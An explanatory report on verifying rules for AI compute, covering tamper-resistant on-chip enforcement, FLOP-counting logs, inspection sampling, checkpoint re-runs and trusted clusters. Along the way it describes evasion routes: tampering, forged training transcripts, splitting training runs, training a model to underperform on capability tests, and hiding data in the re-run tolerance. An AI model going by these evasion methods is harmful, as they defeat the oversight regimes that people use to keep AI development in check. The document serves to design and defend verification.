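# Verifying rules on governed AI compute and finding out how ungoverned compute is used

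## The two verification questions and the terms they need

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Governments can regulate AI, alone or by international agreement, by setting rules for how these chips are used. For instance, they might limit the size of a computation or require a licence before anyone starts a very large one. Such rules need verification, which means that one party (the verifier) must be able to find out whether another (the prover) complies. The prover may be a company or a state, and the verifier may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body.

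The verifier's task depends on whether the chips themselves enforce the rule. Suppose the rule is that nobody may run a very large training computation without a licence, and some chips carry a mechanism that halts any such computation when the licence is missing. For those chips, the verifier checks that the mechanism is there, that it works and that nobody has tampered with it. The verifier doesn't have to learn what the chips computed, because the mechanism would have halted any unlicensed run. Chips without the mechanism could have run anything, so the verifier has to find out which computations they ran, for how long and for whom, and whether the prover's account leaves any out. It also has to know that the chips exist, because it can't request records from a data centre it doesn't know about.

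In AI policy, "compute" means processing hardware. Chips with a mechanism that the verifier can check are governed compute, and all other chips are ungoverned compute. The verifier has to check whether governed compute meets a constraint and reconstruct how ungoverned compute was used, and success at one of these tasks does not mean it can do the other.

### Chips, FLOP and the choice of hardware

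An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 as a unit, converting other chips into H100-equivalents to add up a mixed stock. Operators connect chips into clusters so that thousands can work on one task, and a data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Training creates a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, using a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that shapes an existing model's behaviour. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

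Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a cloud provider would work out each customer's total with a formula from earlier work by Lennart Heim and colleagues:

FLOP used = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

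An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An outsider can establish two of the four factors fairly easily, because the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed and inspectors can count the chips. The other two, utilisation and active time, describe past use, and the proposed audits take them from the provider's own logs and billing records. Without them, a chip count gives only an upper limit on how much computation the chips could have done. Even a correct total doesn't show what the FLOP were for, because the same chips can be used to train a model and later to run one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) traces this problem to computation being "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip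 can perform a given calculation. Satellite images can therefore give another state a rough idea of a data centre's scale, but they cannot show whether the work inside it followed a rule.

AI development needs data and algorithms as well as hardware, and a government could in principle regulate those too, but Harack and colleagues argue that both are much harder to control. An owner of data can hardly prove that no copy exists elsewhere, and controlling algorithms would require controlling the people who know them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists five properties that make them easier to regulate: frontier AI requires compute, large clusters are detectable, an authority can deny people access to chips, it can measure chips, and few companies make or own them. TSMC alone produces about 90 per cent of the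 most advanced AI chips. Electricity is also physical and measurable, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets it aside because it has so many other uses that a full account of it would intrude on far more than AI.

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that policymakers designed the existing compute rules for training, assuming that a model gains its capability during one long, expensive and geographically concentrated computation. The rules typically include no assumptions about inference. As developers use more compute to run models, a verifier who can account for every training run may still miss much of what matters.

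Rules also need a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define in *How to Catch a GPU* as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. They note that negotiators can set it in FLOP or in FLOP per second. The two units require different evidence. Inspectors can check a limit in FLOP per second by estimating capacity from the hardware in front of them, but a limit in total FLOP concerns use, so on ungoverned chips they have to find out how the chips were used in the past.

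### Governed, known and hidden

Governed compute consists of chips that carry a mechanism enforcing agreed rules, where the verifier can check that the mechanism is present and intact. The most developed proposal is the "flexHEG" design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. Such chips are still a proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates from experts, who disagreed about whether hardware-enabled verification could work between states. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought such verification impossible.

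Ungoverned compute, meaning chips on which nothing enforces the rules, is either known or hidden. It is known if the verifier knows that the chips exist and where they are, and hidden if the verifier does not know their existence or location. A chip whose owner is known is therefore still hidden until someone locates it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined verifier could do better.

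Three distinctions run through this subject, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Chips and their uses are *declared* if the prover has reported them and *undeclared* if it has not. A declaration is the prover's own account of its chips and their uses. It is correct if everything in it is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. Nuclear inspectors also apply these two tests.

Chips are *known* if the verifier has found out about them, from the declaration or by other means, and *hidden* otherwise. If a state leaves a data centre off its list and a foreign intelligence service finds it, the chips inside are undeclared but known.

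*Enforced or merely monitored* describes what the hardware does. Enforcement stops a forbidden computation from running, while monitoring produces evidence that somebody then has to interpret and act on. A power meter on an old server only monitors, and so does a chip that issues an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its software or what it has run. The same device can do either job. Petrie and colleagues would let users prove claims such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" while leaving the chip free to run anything, and they treat enforcement as an optional setting. A flexHEG chip with that setting off is excellent for monitoring, but it is not governed compute in the sense used here. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes a similar distinction, generally using "rules"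 for what the device itself enforces and "norms" for anything it could help to verify.

| Case | Declared? | Known to the verifier? | Rule enforced on the chip? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip with an intact mechanism in a registered data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governed |
| Older registered chip with no mechanism | Yes | Yes | No | Known ungoverned |
| Older registered chip with a power meter attached | Yes | Yes | No, only monitored | Known ungoverned |
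| Older chip at a site that the prover left out and a satellite revealed | No | Yes | No | Known ungoverned |
| Governed chip smuggled to a secret site, mechanism intact | Only at its old address | No | Yes | Depends on the tamper-proofing |
| The same chip after the smuggler disables the mechanism | Only at its old address | No | No | Hidden |

A smuggled chip is hard to classify as governed or hidden compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues, optimistically, that if tamper-proofing is good enough, the verifier can rely on the chip to keep applying the rules wherever it is, so nobody needs to locate it to govern it. Aarne and Petrie are more cautious about their own design, and do not expect the enclosure, at least at first, to be perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access to the device. They therefore want inspectors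 to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering, which requires knowing who holds each chip and preferably where it is. On that view, a verifier who has lost track of a governed chip should count it as hidden compute for the time being.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Baker and colleagues write of "declared" and "undeclared" uses and of "hidden" data centres, while Koopmanschap and Barten refer to a "control regime" and the "hidden capacity" outside it. Aarne and Petrie use "non-flexHEG compute" for chips without their mechanism and "unregistered, unverified compute" for small amounts that escape the system. Harack and colleagues apply the word "ungoverned" to activity rather than compute, writing that an exemption for less powerful hardware, such as gaming chips, would leave a significant share of AI work ungoverned. The phrase "ungoverned compute" has no established origin.

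### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues offer the most useful breakdown of what a verifier must establish. They restrict it to large-scale use, by which they mean an amount of computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can perform over several months. Under their scheme the owners and users of large clusters declare in confidence both what they own and what they did with it. The verifier then has four tasks:

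- **1A:** verify that the declared uses are accurate, so that the prover really did the training, inference or non-AI work it claims.
- **1B:** verify that those uses, taken as accurate, have the properties that the rules require.
- **2A:** verify that there are no undeclared large-scale uses of the declared clusters.
- **2B:** verify that there are no undeclared large-scale clusters that someone could use for violations, either inside known data centres or standing alone.

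Subgoals 1A and 1B are separate because a prover can break the rules in two ways while declaring its work. It can lie about a training run, or it can describe the run truthfully and hope that the verifier overlooks a missing safety test. The other two subgoals cover what the prover leaves out of its declarations. If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale use of compute could have broken the rules.

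A regime built on this scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a prover who wants to cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. A verifier with a 95 per cent chance of catching violations under 1A, 1B and 2A, but a 20 per cent chance under 2B, therefore has roughly a 20 per cent chance overall. However, Baker and colleagues note that a prover might combine a small undeclared use of a declared cluster with a small hidden cluster, each below the size that triggers attention. They suggest a safety margin, for example setting the limit for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

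For known ungoverned chips, subgoals 1A, 1B and 2A together amount to reconstructing the chips' history. On governed chips, the mechanism can replace much of that work, because even an undeclared computation cannot break a rule that the chip enforces. Baker and colleagues mention tamper-proof, "compliance-locked" hardware that verifies compliance by blocking violations. Hidden compute falls under subgoal 2B.

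Their scheme doesn't exactly match the governed/ungoverned distinction, because it divides chips by what the prover has declared, while the distinction divides them by what the hardware enforces. An undeclared cluster in a registered data centre falls under 2B although the verifier knows the building, and so does a smuggled chip, even if its mechanism still works. More important, chips are governed only with respect to the rules that their designers built in. If an agreement also requires developers to test new models for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the chips contain no check for that, the verifier still has to deal with 1A and 1B for every chip, governed or not.

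Some technical work covers only part of the scheme. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a cluster's data traffic for later checking. The paper adopts these subgoals but works only on 1A and 2A, and it places undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten, who sort the field by three sub-problems of their own, found a similar emphasis in eight proposals for international agreements, which concentrate on facilities already under control and give less attention to finding the others.

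### A state with a million chips

Suppose a state declares 950,000 H100-equivalents. Of these, 800,000 are governed, meaning that they carry a mechanism that enforces the licensing rule described above, and inspectors can check the mechanism. The other 150,000 are known ungoverned compute. They are older chips without the mechanism, but the state has registered them and inspectors have confirmed where they are. Outside analysts estimate that the state holds about 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in all.

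Suppose the inspectors finish checking the 800,000 chips and find every mechanism intact. They have covered 84 per cent of the declared chips but learned nothing about how the 150,000 older ones were used over the past year. The training run worked out earlier, with 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, would have occupied one in fifteen of the older chips. To rule it out, the inspectors need records or measurements that account for how those chips were used throughout the year, and reason to trust that evidence.

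The remaining 50,000 H100-equivalents are the difference between the analysts' estimate and the declared amount. A hidden data centre of that size could host five such runs at once. But there may be no such data centre, because an overestimate of about 5 per cent would explain the whole gap.

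## Checking that a rule is enforced on a governed chip

In the example of the state with a million chips, inspectors found the mechanism intact on all 800,000 governed ones. How much they can conclude depends on how the mechanism works and how they checked it. Three reports from April 2025 describe the flexHEG design. Petrie and colleagues give the overview, *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the engineering, and *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses its use between states.

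### The parts of the device

A flexHEG adds a small second computer, the guarantee processor, to an AI chip. The guarantee processor runs the code that checks the rule, keeps time, and stores a private cryptographic key that it uses to sign statements. It is much simpler than the AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design for outsiders to examine, which chip companies generally don't do for their main products. It can also be far slower. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could redo a random sample of the AI chip's calculations and compare the results.

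In the most robust version of the design, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so it can block traffic as well as record it. The interlock also encrypts what leaves the chip, so only approved chips can read it and nobody can alter it undetected in transit. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take roughly 3 per cent of its computing power. Engineers could retrofit existing servers by rebuilding the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because operators can replace it without buying a new AI chip.

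Both processors sit in a sealed enclosure with sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls whose electrical resistance changes if somebody cuts it. When the sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its private key, so it can no longer sign anything. The designers can also have it destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Cooling makes tamper protection harder than for other secure hardware, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the enclosure.

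The parties to an agreement will want to change the rules as technology develops. Each device therefore stores the public keys of *n* authorised parties and accepts new software only if at least *k* of them have signed it. If an agreement names five states and requires four signatures, no single state can change the rules or block a change. Owners might ignore an update they dislike, so the device can also be designed to stop working without a valid licence, which must be renewed every few months and specifies the oldest software version still allowed.

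The design also relies on features that commercial processors already have. Secure boot allows a processor to start only with firmware (the low-level code that operates a device) that has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. The guarantee processor can then attest to the software it is running.

### From a written cap to a signed result

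Suppose an agreement forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, about 32,000 H100s would reach that cap in 90 days. A single H100 would need almost 8,000 years, so the devices can enforce the cap only if they combine their counts of each chip's work.

First, somebody has to turn "train a model" into something that a device can measure. Petrie and Aarne use the number of FLOP that could have contributed to a given piece of data, such as a model's weights. Their protocol tracks that number as follows:

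1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero.
2. While the chip works, the interlock counts its FLOP.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the FLOP count of each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions already on the list, it keeps the higher count.

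Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Separate entries take little storage, since a log for a million chips is about 30 megabytes.

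To enforce the cap, the guarantee processor adds up the log and blocks any operation that would take the total past 10²⁶, unless it has a valid licence for the run. This doesn't require a central counter, because chips can't receive each other's work without also receiving the counts.

When the developer exports the finished weights, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. A developer who wants to keep the exact amount of compute private can have the devices combine their records into one signed statement that training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator checks the signature against the device's public key.

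A developer could evade the cap by training up to it, restarting the chips and loading the saved weights as if they were ordinary training data, so that the earlier training isn't counted. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of incoming data. The chips can't use the data until an auditor confirms that the data matching the hash is what the developer claims, or until a waiting period has passed. With a three-month wait, training a 10²⁷ FLOP model in ten successive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than two years. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, provided the devices track the total.

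The protocol assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's FLOP accurately. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to count it, including the chip's built-in performance counters and its power use, but don't settle on one. The total can also be too high or too low. It accumulates from when the chip starts, so two unrelated jobs are added together if the chip doesn't restart between them. But it can omit work that shaped the model if the chip never sent on the results, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

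### What the verifier has to believe

A valid signature does not by itself show that a chip kept to the cap. The verifier has to accept four premises:

1. The device is genuine.
2. Its software is the version that the parties agreed on.
3. The rule as coded captures the rule as agreed.
4. Nobody has tampered with the device.

If all four are true, this chip did not do what the rule forbids. A verifier who is 95 per cent sure of each, and thinks they would fail independently, should be about 81 per cent sure that all four are true.

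A device uses its private key to prove that it is genuine. The manufacturer can publish a table of the matching public keys, and under an international agreement every party that monitors production could publish its own table for comparison. However, an attacker who copies the key out of a device can sign false statements in its name on any computer. Somebody might also sabotage the device at the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore want independent testing, constant supervision of production, and random allocation of devices to customers so that nobody can arrange to buy a sabotaged batch.

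They would also subject about one finished device in 1,000 to much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of the chip. If an attacker has slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the chance of catching the attack at this stage is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

This formula gives the probability that at least one of the bad devices ends up in the sample, though their footnote describes it as the probability that none does. The probability of none is 37 per cent.

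Secure boot, the *k*-of-*n* signatures and attestation help to show that a device runs the approved software, but that software may still contain a mistake or a deliberate weakness. Every device would then have the same flaw, and a state that found it could exploit it on all its devices. A state that helps to design the system may also want to cheat. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is for rival states to design the system together and justify every choice to each other. Another is to fit each device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have it lock if their outputs differ.

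Programmers can test whether the coded rule captures the agreed one by publishing the code and inviting others to get round it. But developers can also get round a rule by changing what they build. In a mixture-of-experts system, for example, each input goes to one or more of several neural networks, called experts. A developer could train the experts separately, keeping each under the cap although the whole system exceeds it, and the chips would have no straightforward way to detect that they belong together. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller experts to make the system perform worse, so they think a cap could still work if negotiators took this into account when setting it. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model took fewer than X operations doesn't establish whether such a limit deals with the risk that worried the parties.

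The hardest premise to establish is probably that nobody has tampered with the device. Engineers can prove some properties of software mathematically, but they have no comparable method for a physical enclosure. Petrie and Aarne counted four products on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a technique that takes specialists a month per chip is little use to someone who needs thousands of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem.

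Repairs make tampering easier to disguise, because technicians in a large data centre will often have a legitimate reason to open the equipment. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't examine 800,000 devices closely, but a random sample can tell them a lot. Suppose the state has tampered with 1 per cent of its governed chips, or 8,000. A randomly chosen chip is then intact with probability 0.99, and the probability that 300 of them are all intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore find at least one tampered chip with probability

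1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The size of the stock hardly matters, and 300 inspections would do about as well with eight million chips. The share of tampered chips matters far more:

| Share tampered with | Number out of 800,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 26% | about 3,000 |
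| 0.01% | 80 | 3% | about 30,000 |

The average number of bad devices in a sample gives a quick estimate of these figures, and the same method works for the factory tests. An average of one gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one bad device, and an average of three gives a 95 per cent chance.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise tampering. If they notice it only half the time, their chance of detecting at least one tampered chip in 300 inspections falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the state can't keep chips out of the sample. A state that can report 1 per cent of its chips as broken or lost, without producing them, can hide all 8,000 tampered chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction. They also want each device to log when it was off, and the owner to explain the gaps.

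Whether 95 per cent is good enough depends on how many tampered chips a violation requires. At the utilisation used earlier, 8,000 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 90 days would take 32,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of the governed stock. If all of them had been tampered with, 300 competent inspections would almost certainly find at least one. Aarne and Petrie also expect that getting round rules on AI development would require many compromised chips.

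The counting protocol gives some reason to doubt this. Each device relies on the log that arrives with the data, so a few compromised devices that attach false logs might mislead many intact ones. Random inspections are a poor way to find a few devices among 800,000. An attacker who only wants to steal a model may need to compromise just one device.

### Why the verifier need not see the workload

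The verifier examines devices, software and signatures, but never the model, the training data or the developer's code. The guarantee processor has access to the workload, makes the comparison inside the enclosure and releases only the result. If the device enforces the rule and the four premises hold, the verifier doesn't need the result.

This matters most between rivals, who may want to check on each other but won't hand over their models. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new verification tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to reveal their secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by amodo, describes the general principle that the parties define a narrow set of claims outsiders can check and keep everything else private, including model weights and customer data.

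This privacy is incomplete. David Dalrymple, who conceived the flexHEG, originally wanted devices so trustworthy that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, think this is infeasible for early versions because inspectors need a registry of owners and locations. A device can also keep a workload private only if it can check the claim about that workload by itself. It can check that a workload uses less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that a model is safe, because nobody can yet define safety precisely enough. To check claims like that, a representative of the verifier might have to study detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember.

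### Enforcement compared with verification

The same FLOP count can be used for verification or enforcement. If the device only verifies, the developer can stop presenting certificates at any time. Other states will notice, but they can then only threaten sanctions or other penalties, and the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to give in to such threats.

An enforcing device guarantees compliance in future runs as well as past ones, which requires more from the hardware than verification does. For verification, the enclosure only has to show signs of a break-in, because the aim is to catch a prover that wants to cheat in secret. But a state that has decided to break an agreement openly doesn't care whether inspectors find a broken seal. To hold such a state to the rule, the device has to permanently disable the AI chip before anyone can remove the enforcement mechanism.

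A smuggled chip that only verifies works just as well in a secret data centre, where nobody asks for certificates, but one that enforces the cap still blocks unlicensed runs there. If the chip also needs a licence for general use, the authorities can refuse to renew the licence once they learn the chip was smuggled. They can't rely on sending a command to switch the chip off, because whoever has it could block the command, but nobody can fake a licence without the signing keys. A smuggled chip with a new three-month licence will keep working within the cap for three months, though a check on its location could stop it sooner.

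Petrie and colleagues also describe commitments in which an owner voluntarily puts its chips under a rule for a fixed period, can't withdraw early, and can prove the commitment to others. This avoids giving outsiders power over the chips. With externally imposed rules, whoever signs the updates and licences could restrict or even shut down someone else's data centres, which is one reason states may resist agreements built on rulesets. The designers suggest a guaranteed minimum, such as small clusters that always keep working, but acknowledge that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in this guarantee later.

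### What a chip cannot determine

A device can enforce a rule only if it can measure a difference between permitted and forbidden computations. A FLOP cap meets this condition, but a ban on malicious use does not. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that looks for vulnerabilities in a computer system. Someone who wants to repair the system and someone who wants to attack it can run the same computation, and the difference lies in what they do with the answer. A chip has no reliable access to that context and can't tell who ultimately benefits from the work.

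Some narrower rules would make misuse harder. A device might block certain kinds of dangerous biological data, or run only approved models with their safeguards switched on. These rules would also stop some legitimate users, because they apply regardless of the user's purpose.

Dangerous capabilities are easier to define than malicious purposes, but still hard to measure on a chip. A rule could require developers to test a model at regular intervals during training, and have the chip block further training if the model scores too high. But developers might train the model to do badly on the tests. Designing tests that withstand this is an open problem, and it's harder if the developer's methods have to stay private.

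The device also can't control how results are used once they leave it. If a developer moves a model's weights to ordinary chips, someone can train the model further there or combine it with other models. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would, and suggest setting thresholds conservatively to allow for it. A stricter rule would allow the weights of powerful models to be released only in encrypted form, for use on other flexHEG devices.

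### What exists in 2026

In 2026 the complete flexHEG is still only a design, but data centres already use chips with some of its parts. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some versions of the relevant security features were already common, because they also protect against hackers. Besides secure boot, these features include confidential computing, in which a processor runs a workload in an isolated environment and can attest to the software loaded there. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, but Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's version was in early access and did not yet work across several servers. Researchers have sometimes found significant vulnerabilities in confidential computing on commercial processors, and Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

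Even without those weaknesses, confidential computing can only verify that a rule was followed, not enforce it. An attestation can show that a particular run used the agreed software, but the owner can do the next run with different software and no attestation. Manufacturers might be able to add some enforcement to existing chips through a firmware update that makes the chips require regular licences. Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around on-chip verification until there has been substantial further research.

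The dedicated guarantee processor and an enclosure suited to AI chips still need to be developed. An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use from outside, which provides evidence about the workload but is far from the full design. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded research programme to develop the technology. Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if the mechanism is easy to add to existing hardware. They estimate that if manufacturers have to build it into new chips instead, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

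## Reconstructing what known ungoverned chips were used for

In the state with a million chips, nothing enforces the licensing rule on the 150,000 older ones, so inspectors have to work out what those chips did. They must confirm that the declared jobs ran (subgoal 1A) and that no other large jobs ran alongside them (subgoal 2A). These tasks need different evidence. Re-running part of a declared job can help to confirm it, but it can't reveal a job that the prover never declared. A power meter can show that the chips were busy when the prover claims they were idle, but it gives only a rough idea of what they were doing.

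| Method | Record | Comparison | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of training | Copies of the model saved during training, with the data and settings | A re-run stretch of training against the copy saved at its end | The declared run produces the declared model |
| Network taps inside a cluster | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The traffic against what the declared code should send | The declared code ran and, if the taps cover every link, little else did |
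| Fingerprints at the cluster's edge | Hashes of all data entering and leaving | Hashes of replayed outputs against the stored hashes | Declared work explains the traffic |
| Power and other analog sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Measured activity against what the declared jobs need | Little chip time is unexplained |
| Workload classification by a cloud provider | Chip-hours, power draw and similar data on each customer's job | The job's pattern against patterns typical of training or inference | The job is probably of the declared type |

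### Re-running parts of a training run

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to use such copies for verification. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory, and stores a hash of it. The moments are random so that the prover can't swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
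2. For every training run, the prover keeps a transcript containing the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, which commit it to the contents without revealing them.
3. Inspectors visit randomly chosen chips, collect the stored hashes, and ask the prover for the transcript that explains each one.
4. The verifier picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is very close to the saved one.
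5. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check whether the run followed the rules, for example on total compute or type of data.

Step 4 comes from earlier work by Jia and colleagues on "proof of learning", which was meant to help developers show they own a model. This step makes verification practical, because repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check. He assumed that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and that the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For a prover with 100,000 H100s, catching a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3,000 chip inspections a year, and catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 60. Scaled from these figures, the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would take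 about 250. The 90 per cent chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a chip holds no incriminating weights until the run has passed the limit.

The snapshots in step 1 need firmware that the owner can't replace, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to retrofit. A verifier can still re-run training on those chips from the checkpoints the prover hands over. But it has no independent hashes that the prover's reported runs must explain, so it has no way to notice a run the prover left out.

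### Forged transcripts

A dishonest prover could write a false transcript that ends in the right weights. A reliable test would accept almost every honest transcript and make forgery require so much compute that nobody would attempt it. Shavit defines this standard mathematically but leaves open the problem of finding a method that provably meets it. Proof of learning does not meet it, because other researchers soon found ways to fool the original version. Checking transcripts is also harder than the task proof of learning was designed for, because the forger has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training.

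Some rules would make forgery harder. If every run has to start from random weights generated from a known seed, the prover can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Another rule could require the prover to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save. This doesn't work well when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist in advance.

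Baker and colleagues describe other tricks. A prover might join pieces of different runs, so that only the joins look wrong. A random sample would probably miss them, so the verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Choi and colleagues proposed one in 2023, based on the fact that a model tends to memorize the data it was trained on most recently. If a checkpoint hasn't memorized the data that the transcript places just before it, the two don't match. A prover might also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues think the existing defences are powerful, but note that testing has been limited and that new attacks may emerge.

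### Why both sides have to trust the computer that re-runs the work

The prover won't send its model and training data to a rival's data centre. The verifier can't accept a re-run on the prover's own machines, because they could return the answer that the verifier expects without doing the work. The usual solution is a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides secure and that has no outside connection.

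In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies the chips, guards them against tampering and operates them. The prover supervises the operators, searches people as they leave, and limits how much information leaves the room. It may also enclose the room in a metal cage to block radio signals. The verifier learns whether the re-run matched and whether the work passed the agreed tests, while the model stays in the room.

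To reproduce the prover's results closely, the verifier may want to use the same kind of chip as the prover. If a manufacturer in the prover's country made that chip, it could contain a hidden backdoor. The verifier could instead emulate the chip in software on hardware it trusts, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

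In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests a way to use a chip without trusting it. The verifier builds a simple device that sends the chip the inputs of a computation but withholds the result the prover claimed. The chip runs the computation, and the device compares the two results. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it doesn't know the claimed result.

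Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model or the user's request. These proofs still take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a measurement of about 800 seconds of chip time per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current models. But a verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests. In his example, a company that sets aside 100 of its 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.028 per cent of the declared requests broke the rules.

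### Why an honest re-run may not match

Even an honest prover may get slightly different numbers when it repeats a computation. Chips round their results after each step, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they work in parallel and don't always add numbers in the same order. In training, these differences build up from step to step.

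The verifier therefore has to accept results that match only approximately, and a dishonest prover can exploit this tolerance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much information a prover could hide in the text a model generates, based on tests that Rinberg and colleagues ran in 2025 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. With the tolerance set so that honest work would fail the check only once in 10,000 times, a prover could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 17 bits if nobody checked. A data centre with 200,000 busy chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so its owner could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days.

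If the false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 applies to each token, a verifier who replays a million tokens of honest work will flag about 100 of them. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how many mismatches justify an investigation.

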